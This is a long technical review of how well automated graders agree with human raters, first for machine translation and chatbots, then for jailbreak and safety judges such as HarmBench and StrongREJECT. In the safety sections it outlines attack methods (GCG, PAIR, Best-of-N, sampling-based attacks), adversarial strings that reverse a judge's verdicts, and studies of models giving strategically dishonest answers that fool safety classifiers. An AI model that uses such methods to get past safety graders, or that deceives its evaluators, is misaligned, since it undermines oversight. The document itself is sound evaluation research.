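In 2025, the WMT organisers prompted 12 general language models to act as judges. The table compares three of them with other graders on the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The first column of figures gives soft pairwise accuracy for systems, and the second gives accuracy on pairs of translations of the same passage.

| Grader | Type | Systems | Passages |
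|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Matches runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Matches runs of words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LLM judge | 0.730 | 0.176 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

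GPT-4.1 was the best grader of translation systems, but on single passages it did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which scores a translation without using the source text or a reference and so cannot check whether it is faithful. A researcher might rely on this evidence to choose between two systems with GPT-4.1, but it gives no reason to trust GPT-4.1's score for a particular translation.

The comparison with chrF and BLEU is uneven because those metrics had a human reference for every passage and the LLM judges had none. References seem to help models too. TASER-Ref, built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.549 on single passages, while the version without references scored 0.499.

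The success of the old metrics surprised Lavie and colleagues, since trained metrics had done better in other recent years. They suggest possible causes, including harder and longer passages, fewer passages per language and a wider range of languages, but do not settle on one. The old metrics also depend on good references. BLEU's system-level accuracy was 0.151 lower in language pairs where human raters ranked the reference low than in pairs where they ranked it first.

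Human raters were better than any grader at spotting some complete failures. Several systems had replied in the wrong language, dialect or script. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if the first human rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, then tested how well a second rater and each grader found these cases. For Egyptian Arabic, the second rater's F1 was 98%, compared with 77% for Claude 4, the best grader on average. For Serbian, the figures were 86% and 73%. But for Russian, the second rater scored only 13% and Claude 16%, so the two raters hardly agreed about which translations had failed.

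In the 2025 data, a lead of about 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU's own scores, but it took a lead of 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. For GPT-4.1's marks, the corresponding leads were 1.5 and 6.1 points. These figures pool 14 language pairs, so the right threshold for any one pair may differ. In Post's experiment, preparing the same text differently moved BLEU by up to 1.8 points, so an undisclosed setting can create a lead that looks significant but that human raters would probably not confirm.

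WMT held its next round in October 2026. The title of the findings paper, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), includes the conclusion "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". That would help reproducibility, since researchers can keep copies of open models.

The 2026 scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs, many of them new, and its references are now edited machine translations or software output, rather than translations written from scratch by translators. Human raters also now see several translations of a document on one screen and give marks in steps of five, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. In *Pterodactyl*, which describes a grader they entered, Garland and Berger (2026) point out that a pass mark chosen on 2025 data may not be the best one for 2026, so they looked for a prompt whose results changed little when they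 moved the pass mark.

In 2026, Kanojia and colleagues generated up to 26 translations of each document, used software to choose one, mostly by its MetricX score, and entered the chosen translations in the conference like any other system. Human raters rated them level with the strongest systems when the software had chosen a translation from a leading model, but up to 17 points lower when it had not. Of the 198 translations into Kazakh chosen by an earlier version of the software, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in Russian. Zouhar and colleagues had found the same weakness in COMET two years earlier.

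### LLM judges outside translation

LLM judges became popular for grading chatbots after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and human raters preferred the same answer in more than 80% of pairs, about the same rate at which the raters agreed with one another. Many researchers took this as justification for replacing human raters with GPT-4.

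Human votes on MT-Bench are less consistent than those figures suggest. *BayesJudge* (2026) took 303 comparisons with exactly two human votes each and tried to predict one of the votes. Majority voting, which here used only the other person's vote, was right 65.6% of the time. A statistical model that also used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini was right 71.3% of the time. Only a fifth of the comparisons were used for testing, so the two methods differ by only a few votes.

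WMT-style testing has since spread to other tasks. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a campaign in which teams submit graders for language models' answers, and the organisers compare the graders' scores with human annotations using pairwise accuracy and Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. At WMT, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected human annotations for a benchmark in 30 languages that covers summaries, open-ended writing and the performance of LLM judges.

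Many graders have to mark each answer on its own, without comparing it to another. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND report, April 2026) compared five ways of setting up such a grader, using five language models and four benchmarks that experts had marked. It measured the average distance between the grader's mark and the expert's, as a share of the scale. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalizes a grader that ranks the answers correctly but marks them all too harshly.

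The simplest method, a single rubric, did best and reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria or searching automatically for a better prompt, did worse. The automatic searches often overfitted to synthetic training data. In several cases the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The report recommends using LLM graders to replace or supplement non-experts. Its results don't show that LLM graders can replace experts, because the experts' marks were the standard for measuring accuracy.

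*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automated judge can be badly wrong about work that requires expertise. In the study, 105 researchers compared literature reviews on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. Human drafts ranked first on all five criteria, and AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons against them on overall usefulness. When Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the same comparisons, it ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten on overall usefulness and GPT-5.2 first.

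Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.467 between the judge's ranking and the experts', and conclude that such judges are unreliable without calibration. But nearly all the disagreement concerns the human drafts. Their published ratings for overall usefulness give a correlation of about 0.64 for all ten entrants (it is unclear why this differs from 0.467) and 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone. The judge and the experts rank those nine systems in the same order except for two swapped pairs of neighbours.

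So the judge would have worked well for comparing AI systems but very badly for testing whether AI had caught up with people. This is the reverse of the outlier problem at WMT, because here a single unusual entrant hides good agreement on the rest. A validation study has to include the kind of text that the judge will later grade, because this judge would have passed a study that used only AI-written reviews.

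Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on overall usefulness in 74.7% of cases, but Qwen agreed with the experts in only 60.6%, so checking one judge against the other would not have revealed the disagreement with experts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both judges give higher scores to fluent, polished text. They raised the rank correlation from 0.467 to 0.792 by showing the judge examples of expert decisions on similar reviews, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. This method requires a set of expert judgments for each new task.

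### Agreement beyond chance

A high rate of agreement can arise largely by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable, and do so at random. They will both say "acceptable" for 81% of the answers and both say "unacceptable" for 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

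If the two raters agree on 90% of the answers and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had called half of the answers acceptable, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A rate of agreement therefore means little unless the author also reports how common each label was.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to numerical marks and to more than two raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the marks were shuffled among the texts. Suppose a person gives three texts 60, 70 and 80, and a judge gives them 40, 50 and 60. Pearson's correlation is 1, because the judge is always 20 points lower. Alpha is 0, because the two marks for the same text disagree as much as marks picked at random. Alpha is therefore the better guide for setting a pass mark, while correlation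 is enough if the same judge marks every system.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used alpha to test whether four language models could replace professional translation raters. They replaced each human rater in turn with a model and recalculated the group's agreement. On English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2023 conference, the human raters agreed significantly better with one another than with the models, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them on Chinese to English. Every alpha value, including those for the human raters alone, was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

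### What accuracy means when people disagree

Matching human agreement is a low standard when people agree so little. Almaghout and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed about which passages were free of errors. The F1 was 0.10 between two people and 0.15 between Qwen3.5-397B and a person. The model's higher score is statistically significant, but neither figure would justify publishing a translation unchecked. In long, nearly perfect texts, raters often disagreed about whether a small flaw counted as an error.

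An automated grader can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose all the raters give the same verdict on 70 of 100 replies and split 60 to 40 on the other 30. Two raters chosen at random will agree on all of the 70 and on 52% of the 30 (0.6² + 0.4²), or 85.6% overall. A grader that always gives the more popular verdict will agree with a random rater on all of the 70 and on 60% of the 30, or 88% overall. No grader can exceed 88%, because it can't predict which side of a split a particular rater will take.

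Researchers often reduce this noise by asking several people and treating the majority verdict as correct. *FiRE* (2026), a study of LLM judges for translation, uses three raters and describes majority voting as common practice in the field. But the majority in a small group often differs from the majority in the wider population. With a 60–40 split, three raters will produce the less popular verdict 35% of the time, five raters 32% and eleven raters 25%. In the example above, a grader that always gave the more popular verdict would score only about 89% against the majority votes of three raters, entirely because of errors in the labels.

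Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many human raters each example needs for a reproducible comparison of models, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They built a simulator based on five sets of real ratings, which covered toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They made one simulated model worse than another by a known amount and tested thousands of ways to divide ratings between more examples and more raters per example. The usual one to five raters per example were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if divided well.

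The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between examples and raters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Many examples with a few raters each are better for measuring accuracy against the majority verdict, because wrong labels on individual examples then matter less. Measuring how well a model reproduces the spread of opinion works better with fewer examples and many more raters. One such measure, total variation, compares the shares of people and of model outputs that choose each label, and 0 is a perfect match. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% do not, a grader that always answers "toxic" is right by majority vote but has a total variation of 0.4.

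Related simulations suggest that ten raters may still be too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) covered seven datasets and found that, for the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took into account that the same person rates many items and may be consistently strict or lenient. For one measure of error, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. These numbers apply to particular datasets and measures, but they are far above the three raters common in translation research.

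*North Small Translate* (2026) describes training a translation model to find errors and estimate quality. Training on human labels alone barely improved the model, possibly because the raters were inconsistent, so the developers used labels from a strong LLM judge instead. A grader trained this way may well agree closely with that judge, but models can agree with each other and still disagree with experts, as the two judges in *LitReview Arena* did.

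## Agreement with human labels on harmful outputs

The human labels used to test safety graders are simpler than translation ratings, often just "harmful" or "harmless". But many of the labeled replies are unusual because they come from attacks designed to make a model behave abnormally. In 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT reported that their graders, both popular, agreed closely with human labels. In 2026, one audit found the HarmBench classifier about 90% accurate, and another found it close to chance.

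### The 2024 validations

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected human labels for about 600 replies from many models and attacks, including both replies that their classifier flagged and replies that it passed. Labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a malicious program counted even if it had bugs. The team adjusted a set of GPT-4 prompts until GPT-4's verdicts matched these labels well, then trained the smaller Llama 2 13B to imitate GPT-4.

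The resulting classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the replies. An earlier GPT-4 judge agreed on 88.4%, a search for refusal phrases on 69.9% and Llama Guard on 66.9%. The 93.2% is probably a little too high, because the researchers had tuned the GPT-4 prompts on the same labels. They also tested three kinds of unusual reply: ones that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers a different request. The classifier correctly labeled 93% to 98% of these, while Llama Guard correctly labeled only 51% of the replies that began with a refusal.

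Because an attack can learn to exploit a grader, Mazeika and colleagues supplied a separate classifier for developing attacks and kept the official one for final scores. On the labelled replies, the development classifier made 51 errors and the official one made 41. They shared 26 of these errors, but would share only three or four if their errors were unrelated. The team considered the two classifiers different enough, but with this much overlap, an attack that learns to fool one may often fool the other.

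*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* instead judged replies by how useful they would be to somebody with harmful aims. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 replies from 1 to 5. The replies came from four models, 17 jailbreaks and 60 requests. The researchers took the median rating, rescaled it from 0 to 1, and compared it with the scores of nine graders, six of which appear below. Bias is the average amount by which a grader overrates replies, and error is the average distance from the human score in either direction. The last column compares how the grader and the labellers ranked the jailbreaks on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

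| Grader | Bias | Error, all replies | Error, replies people rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| LLM judge from the PAIR attack | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
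| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

StrongREJECT comes in two versions. One gives the rubric to a general model, here GPT-4o-mini, and the other is a small model, Gemma 2B, trained to imitate the rubric's scores. Both versions and the HarmBench classifier did well, but all three were off by about a fifth to a quarter of the scale on replies that people considered at least slightly harmful.

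The average error over all replies can mislead. OpenAI's moderation tool missed most of the harm, yet its error of 0.197 was slightly lower than the PAIR judge's. Most replies in the sample were harmless, so a grader that rarely flags anything does well on this measure. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) makes the same point and also reports F1 on StrongREJECT's labelled replies, 21% of which were successful jailbreaks. The F1 of a plain LLM judge ranged from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model used.

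### Four judges on HarmBench's own labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier on them, along with three small general models given a short prompt asking for a one-word verdict. People had labelled 45% of the replies harmful. The last column of the table, the share of replies each judge flagged, is calculated from Gao's other figures.

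| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

The same replies would give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 52 harmless replies and missed about 7 harmful ones, so it overstated the success rate by eight percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy of 57% is barely better than the 55% a judge would get by calling every reply harmless.

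Gao's figure of 90.1% for the classifier is three points below the one Mazeika and colleagues published. Gao stored the models' weights in 4 bits so that they would fit on a free graphics processor. This changed only 1.3% of the classifier's classifications, so it cannot account for the whole difference.

Gao advises researchers to prefer a dedicated classifier to an LLM judge. The evidence for that advice is weak, because Gao tested three very small LLM judges and did not tune the prompt. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general models with five kinds of prompt on 534 labelled items. Of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, they kept only Qwen2.5-7B, which met their minimum average F1 of 0.85. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 0.29 in Gao's test.

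The two set-ups differed in several ways. Biskupski and Kleber asked the judge to explain its verdict, and most of their items were ordinary questions and answers, with only 34 jailbreak attempts. A recall of 17% therefore cannot be a fixed property of the model. They conclude that GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agree well with human labels, and that the best prompt depends on the model. But one person labelled all their items, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. They had to leave out OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful.

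Gao then tried to make each judge reverse its correct "harmful" verdicts without changing the harmful text. Adding harmless framing, such as a refusal sentence at the start, reversed between 57% and 100% of the LLM judges' verdicts but only 3.4% of the classifier's. The rates for the two Qwen judges are based on 47 and 16 replies. A stronger attack used the classifier's published weights to find misleading strings of 20 tokens, which reversed 21 of 30 verdicts when added. Two people checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 harmful. In two cases, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people too.

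### An audit with results close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is much harsher, concluding that judges do "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" when they grade attacks. The study put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models: Gemma 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

They used five kinds of attack. Direct prompting sends the plain request, in this case repeatedly. GCG adds a string of tokens chosen to make the model start its reply by agreeing, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's verdicts to choose the tokens. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions.

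*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people rate replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. Instructions could count as harmful even if they would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid labellers rated another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The abstract and the ICML 2026 listing give the same total, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper must be a mistake.

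The paper also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 replies. The counts appear to be right, because higher ratings were rarer than lower ones, which would be impossible if 78% of the replies were rated 3 to 5.

The researchers then selected 2,746 replies so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. They ran four judges on them: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The paper gives the average across all judges as 57% in one passage and 53% in another.

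A different threshold for JailJudge would not have helped much. JailJudge gives a graded score, so Schwinn and colleagues calculated its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

### How the choice of replies explains the clash

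The main reason is the choice of replies that people labelled. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues first ran the trained version of StrongREJECT on all the replies and labelled only those it scored above 0.5. They reasoned that most of the rest would be plain refusals, on which people and judges agree.

However accurate a judge is overall, it scores exactly 50% on a balanced set of replies that it flagged as harmful. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 190 of the harmful replies and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, so it is right 95% of the time. A balanced test set drawn only from the flagged replies could contain 40 harmful and 40 harmless ones. The judge called all 80 harmful, so it is right about 40. This selection removes all 760 of its correct "harmless" verdicts and 150 of its 190 correct "harmful" ones, but keeps all 40 of its false positives.

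Schwinn and colleagues tested other judges on StrongREJECT's positives, so 50% was not inevitable. On a balanced set, a judge's accuracy is

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier flagged 97% of harmful replies and about 16% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent of StrongREJECT's, the same rates would apply here and it would score about 91%. To score 58% while catching 97% of the harmful replies, it would have to flag 81% of the harmless ones, repeating most of StrongREJECT's false alarms.

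An accuracy of 45% on one combination of model and attack may be below 50% only by chance. The 2,746 replies are split across 20 combinations, or about 137 each, and with that many replies a judge that guessed would often score four or five points above or below 50%.

The results for the HarmBench classifier in four studies fit this explanation.

| Study | Replies tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
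| Mazeika and colleagues | About 600, flagged and unflagged | 93% |
| Gao | 596 from the same validation set | 90% |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | 400, including refusals | 88% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, direct requests | Only replies flagged by StrongREJECT, half of them harmful | 45% and 58% |

Agreement with human labels can remain high when the classes are balanced. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three people labelled 100 replies, 49 of them harmful, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 96. Agreement can also remain high when refusals are removed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* includes a set of 330 replies without explicit refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's rubric, run on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model,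 classified 93.0% of the 330 replies correctly, well above the 78% that a judge would get by always answering "failed". On the same replies, the JailbreakBench judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

Some of the drop that Schwinn and colleagues found may still be real. The HarmBench classifier's developers validated it on models and attacks from 2023 and early 2024, and it may do worse on replies produced with later models and attacks. To separate that effect from the effect of selection, researchers would also have to label a random sample of the replies that StrongREJECT passed.

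### What the 6,642 labels establish

The labels are strong evidence that StrongREJECT's trained model flagged too many replies as harmful. People judged only 22% of the flagged replies harmful, even though the labelling rules were broad enough to count faulty instructions as harmful. In the 2024 validation, the same grader had shown almost no bias.

Repeated attempts can explain much of the difference. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, which would be excellent in most tests. If a model refuses a request 10,000 times, the grader will produce about 50 false alarms, and the usual rule counts an attack as a success after a single one. The 22% therefore partly reflects how many attempts the attacks made, and does not describe how the grader performs on ordinary replies.

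False alarms can also change which attack looks best. In one example from Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before calling the attack a success. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged replies is harmful. But replies to the same request are not independent. If a model never helps with a particular request, all ten flagged replies are false alarms.

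Another result concerns agreement among judges. Schwinn and colleagues measured it with a score based on entropy:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. With four judges, S is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. Requests with high agreement did not reliably have high accuracy, and on several of them the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining judge could be right as little as 17% of the time. The selection of replies exaggerates this, since it concentrates the cases that had already fooled one grader. Yet these are the very cases in which a researcher would want a second opinion, and the other judges mostly repeated the mistake.

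The HarmBench classifier does better against the hand labels in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of best-of-N attacks. The labels cover 500 of about four million replies from one small model, including both replies that the Granite and HarmBench graders flagged and replies they passed. After weighting the sample to match the full set, the study estimates that 14% of the replies flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench and 88% of those flagged by both. Adding a second grader can therefore help if it makes different mistakes from the first.

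The same labels include 96 replies that both graders had passed, 3 of which were harmful. If that rate held across millions of unflagged replies, the missed harmful replies would far outnumber the 5,092 replies that both graders flagged. Schwinn and colleagues labelled no unflagged replies, so their audit cannot estimate how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

### ReliableBench and what it leaves out

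Schwinn and colleagues offer a remedy called ReliableBench. They ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the four judges had graded the replies to each, and kept the 41 with the highest accuracy. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies that at most one of the four judges had graded correctly, for testing new judges.

The gain is probably smaller than it appears, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Each request had only about 27 replies, so some requests could look easy to grade by luck. Even if all 100 were equally hard to grade, picking the best 41 afterwards could raise the average by up to about nine points. The 41 requests held up across the models and attacks in the study, but a proper test would use new replies.

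ReliableBench also narrows what a safety score measures. Schwinn and colleagues found that grading accuracy varied with the kind of harm, and suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than open violence. If so, dropping requests that are hard to grade would remove more of the propaganda, and a model that readily writes it could still score well. They warn that existing tests may already favour harms that are easy to detect, and a benchmark selected for ease of grading would favour them more. The subset is better suited to comparing attacks, where a smaller set of clear cases may be enough, than to supporting claims about how safe a model is overall.

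### Checks on newer judges

Neither audit tested a strong recent model as the judge, and the evidence on such models comes mostly from short checks in papers about attacks. One of the more careful checks is in *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), an October paper on attacks spread over several turns. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 between them, and *ATTCK-R* compared three judges with the agreed labels. The F1 was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini had agreed closely with people in 2024, when *StrongREJECT* used it to apply its rubric to single replies.

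Rahman and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B as their judge and estimate that it wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of harmful ones. The students and judges used three levels (no violation, violation and severe violation), but the researchers merged the upper two before calculating F1, because even experts often disagree about severity. Their published attack success rate counts only severe violations, so the judge's F1 of 86% does not measure how well it identifies the violations included in that rate.

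Agreement was higher in other checks. In *RedDarwin* (2026), the judge deepseek-v4-flash gave the same yes/no verdict as one annotator on 95 of 100 replies and as the other on 96, and it labeled slightly more attacks successful than either annotator did. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), an old version of GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92% of replies. A keyword search agreed with the majority on 62% and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless replies.

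A sample of 100 replies gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy, since 96 correct verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The replies in the *Attention-Guided Reward* study also seem to have been clear cases, because the three people who labelled them agreed almost perfectly. Most jailbreak graders would probably do well on such a sample.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a better way to use difficult cases. One person labelled 250 replies, including extra ones from just above and below the judge's threshold of 0.5. The person and the judge agreed on only 80% of these replies, with a kappa of 0.59. The researchers then weighted the disagreements by how common each range of scores was in the full data. Switching to human labels would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, without reversing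 any of the paper's main comparisons. Schwinn and colleagues could have estimated the judges' accuracy on all replies by including some unflagged replies and using a similar weighting.

One-sided errors still appear in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), where a human audit showed that the judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. This inflates the measured vulnerability.

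Some researchers use two strong judge models to guard against false alarms. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) counts a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both label it harmful. The two models gave the same label to 78% to 98% of replies, depending on the setting, and disagreed most about partial compliance. Requiring both labels can only reduce false alarms, but it misses more harmful replies.

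Nearly all these checks concern requests for overtly harmful help. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, looked at less overt cases, such as financial advice. They had no human labels, so they measured whether each of six judges gave the same verdict on a reply and its translations into five languages. Five were more consistent on violence and crime than on regulated advice, while the sixth, GPT-4o-mini, gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it, while other judges accepted it. A judge validated on bomb-making requests may therefore be unreliable at assessing whether a chatbot's financial advice is safe.

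### Answers that sound harmful but are false

A comparison with human labels misses some errors because the answers that cause them deceive people too. A model asked how to open a particular lock might confidently describe a method that cannot work. Schwinn and colleagues cite *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which found that models sometimes give deceptive answers like this and that these fool safety classifiers. The model then looks less safe than it is, because the grader counts a useless answer as harmful.

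HarmBench's rules make the problem hard to detect. They count a sincere attempt as harmful even if it fails, and a labeller who reads only the reply cannot tell a failed attempt from a deliberate fake. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers followed a similar rule. If they had counted only instructions that work, they could have judged fewer than 22% of the flagged replies harmful.

StrongREJECT is meant to measure usefulness, but its rubric scores how specific and convincing a reply is, and a false answer can be both. Catching the error requires a judge with enough knowledge of the subject. Schwinn and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 finding that judges respond more to malicious wording than to real harmful knowledge, and that many supposed jailbreaks were invented or useless in practice.

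False answers also arise without deception. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports a test of 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak because its developers removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. A grader that mainly checks for refusals will therefore overrate the jailbreaks that most damage a model's answers.

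Finding such errors requires labellers who can check the facts. StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the replies without spreading dangerous knowledge. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves untested how well any grader can recognise false answers that only a specialist could check.

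## When two attack success rates measure different things

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the grader makes no mistakes, because each rate also depends on which requests the tester chose, how many replies the model gave to each, and how the tester combined the verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook differences in these choices when they call one model safer or one jailbreak stronger. They first assume a perfect grader to separate this problem from grading errors.

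### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak tests with clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment in a trial survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat these percentages as estimates of the survival rates that each treatment would produce in the wider population. Those population rates are the estimands. To call the new treatment better, doctors must also judge that three-year survival is what matters, when side effects or cost might matter too.

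Chouldechova and colleagues found that some well-cited jailbreak papers compare attack success rates that measure different things. Medical researchers would hardly make the equivalent mistake of comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Some patients die in the third year, so the new treatment could appear better without being better. A significance test would not fix this, however many patients took part.

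They set two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate be worth comparing for the conclusion in question. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its intended quantity. Checking either condition requires specifying what counts as success, what population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do. A precise definition of success can still be a bad one. For example, a tester could define harm as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

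Even a test with one reply per request can be used to estimate two different quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, distinguish performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same request and complies with 32 of 50 harmful requests. Its rate on those 50 is exactly 64%. If they are a random sample of a much larger set, its rate on that set could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

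### One attempt against 392

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their attack had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had one of 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

The two scores came from different counting rules. Generation Exploitation keeps the wording of a request fixed and varies the settings that control randomness in the model's output. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and collected eight replies with each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as a success if a classifier judged that reply harmful. For GCG, they refined the added string of tokens over 500 steps and then collected a single reply.

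If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 0.56% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the published 89%.

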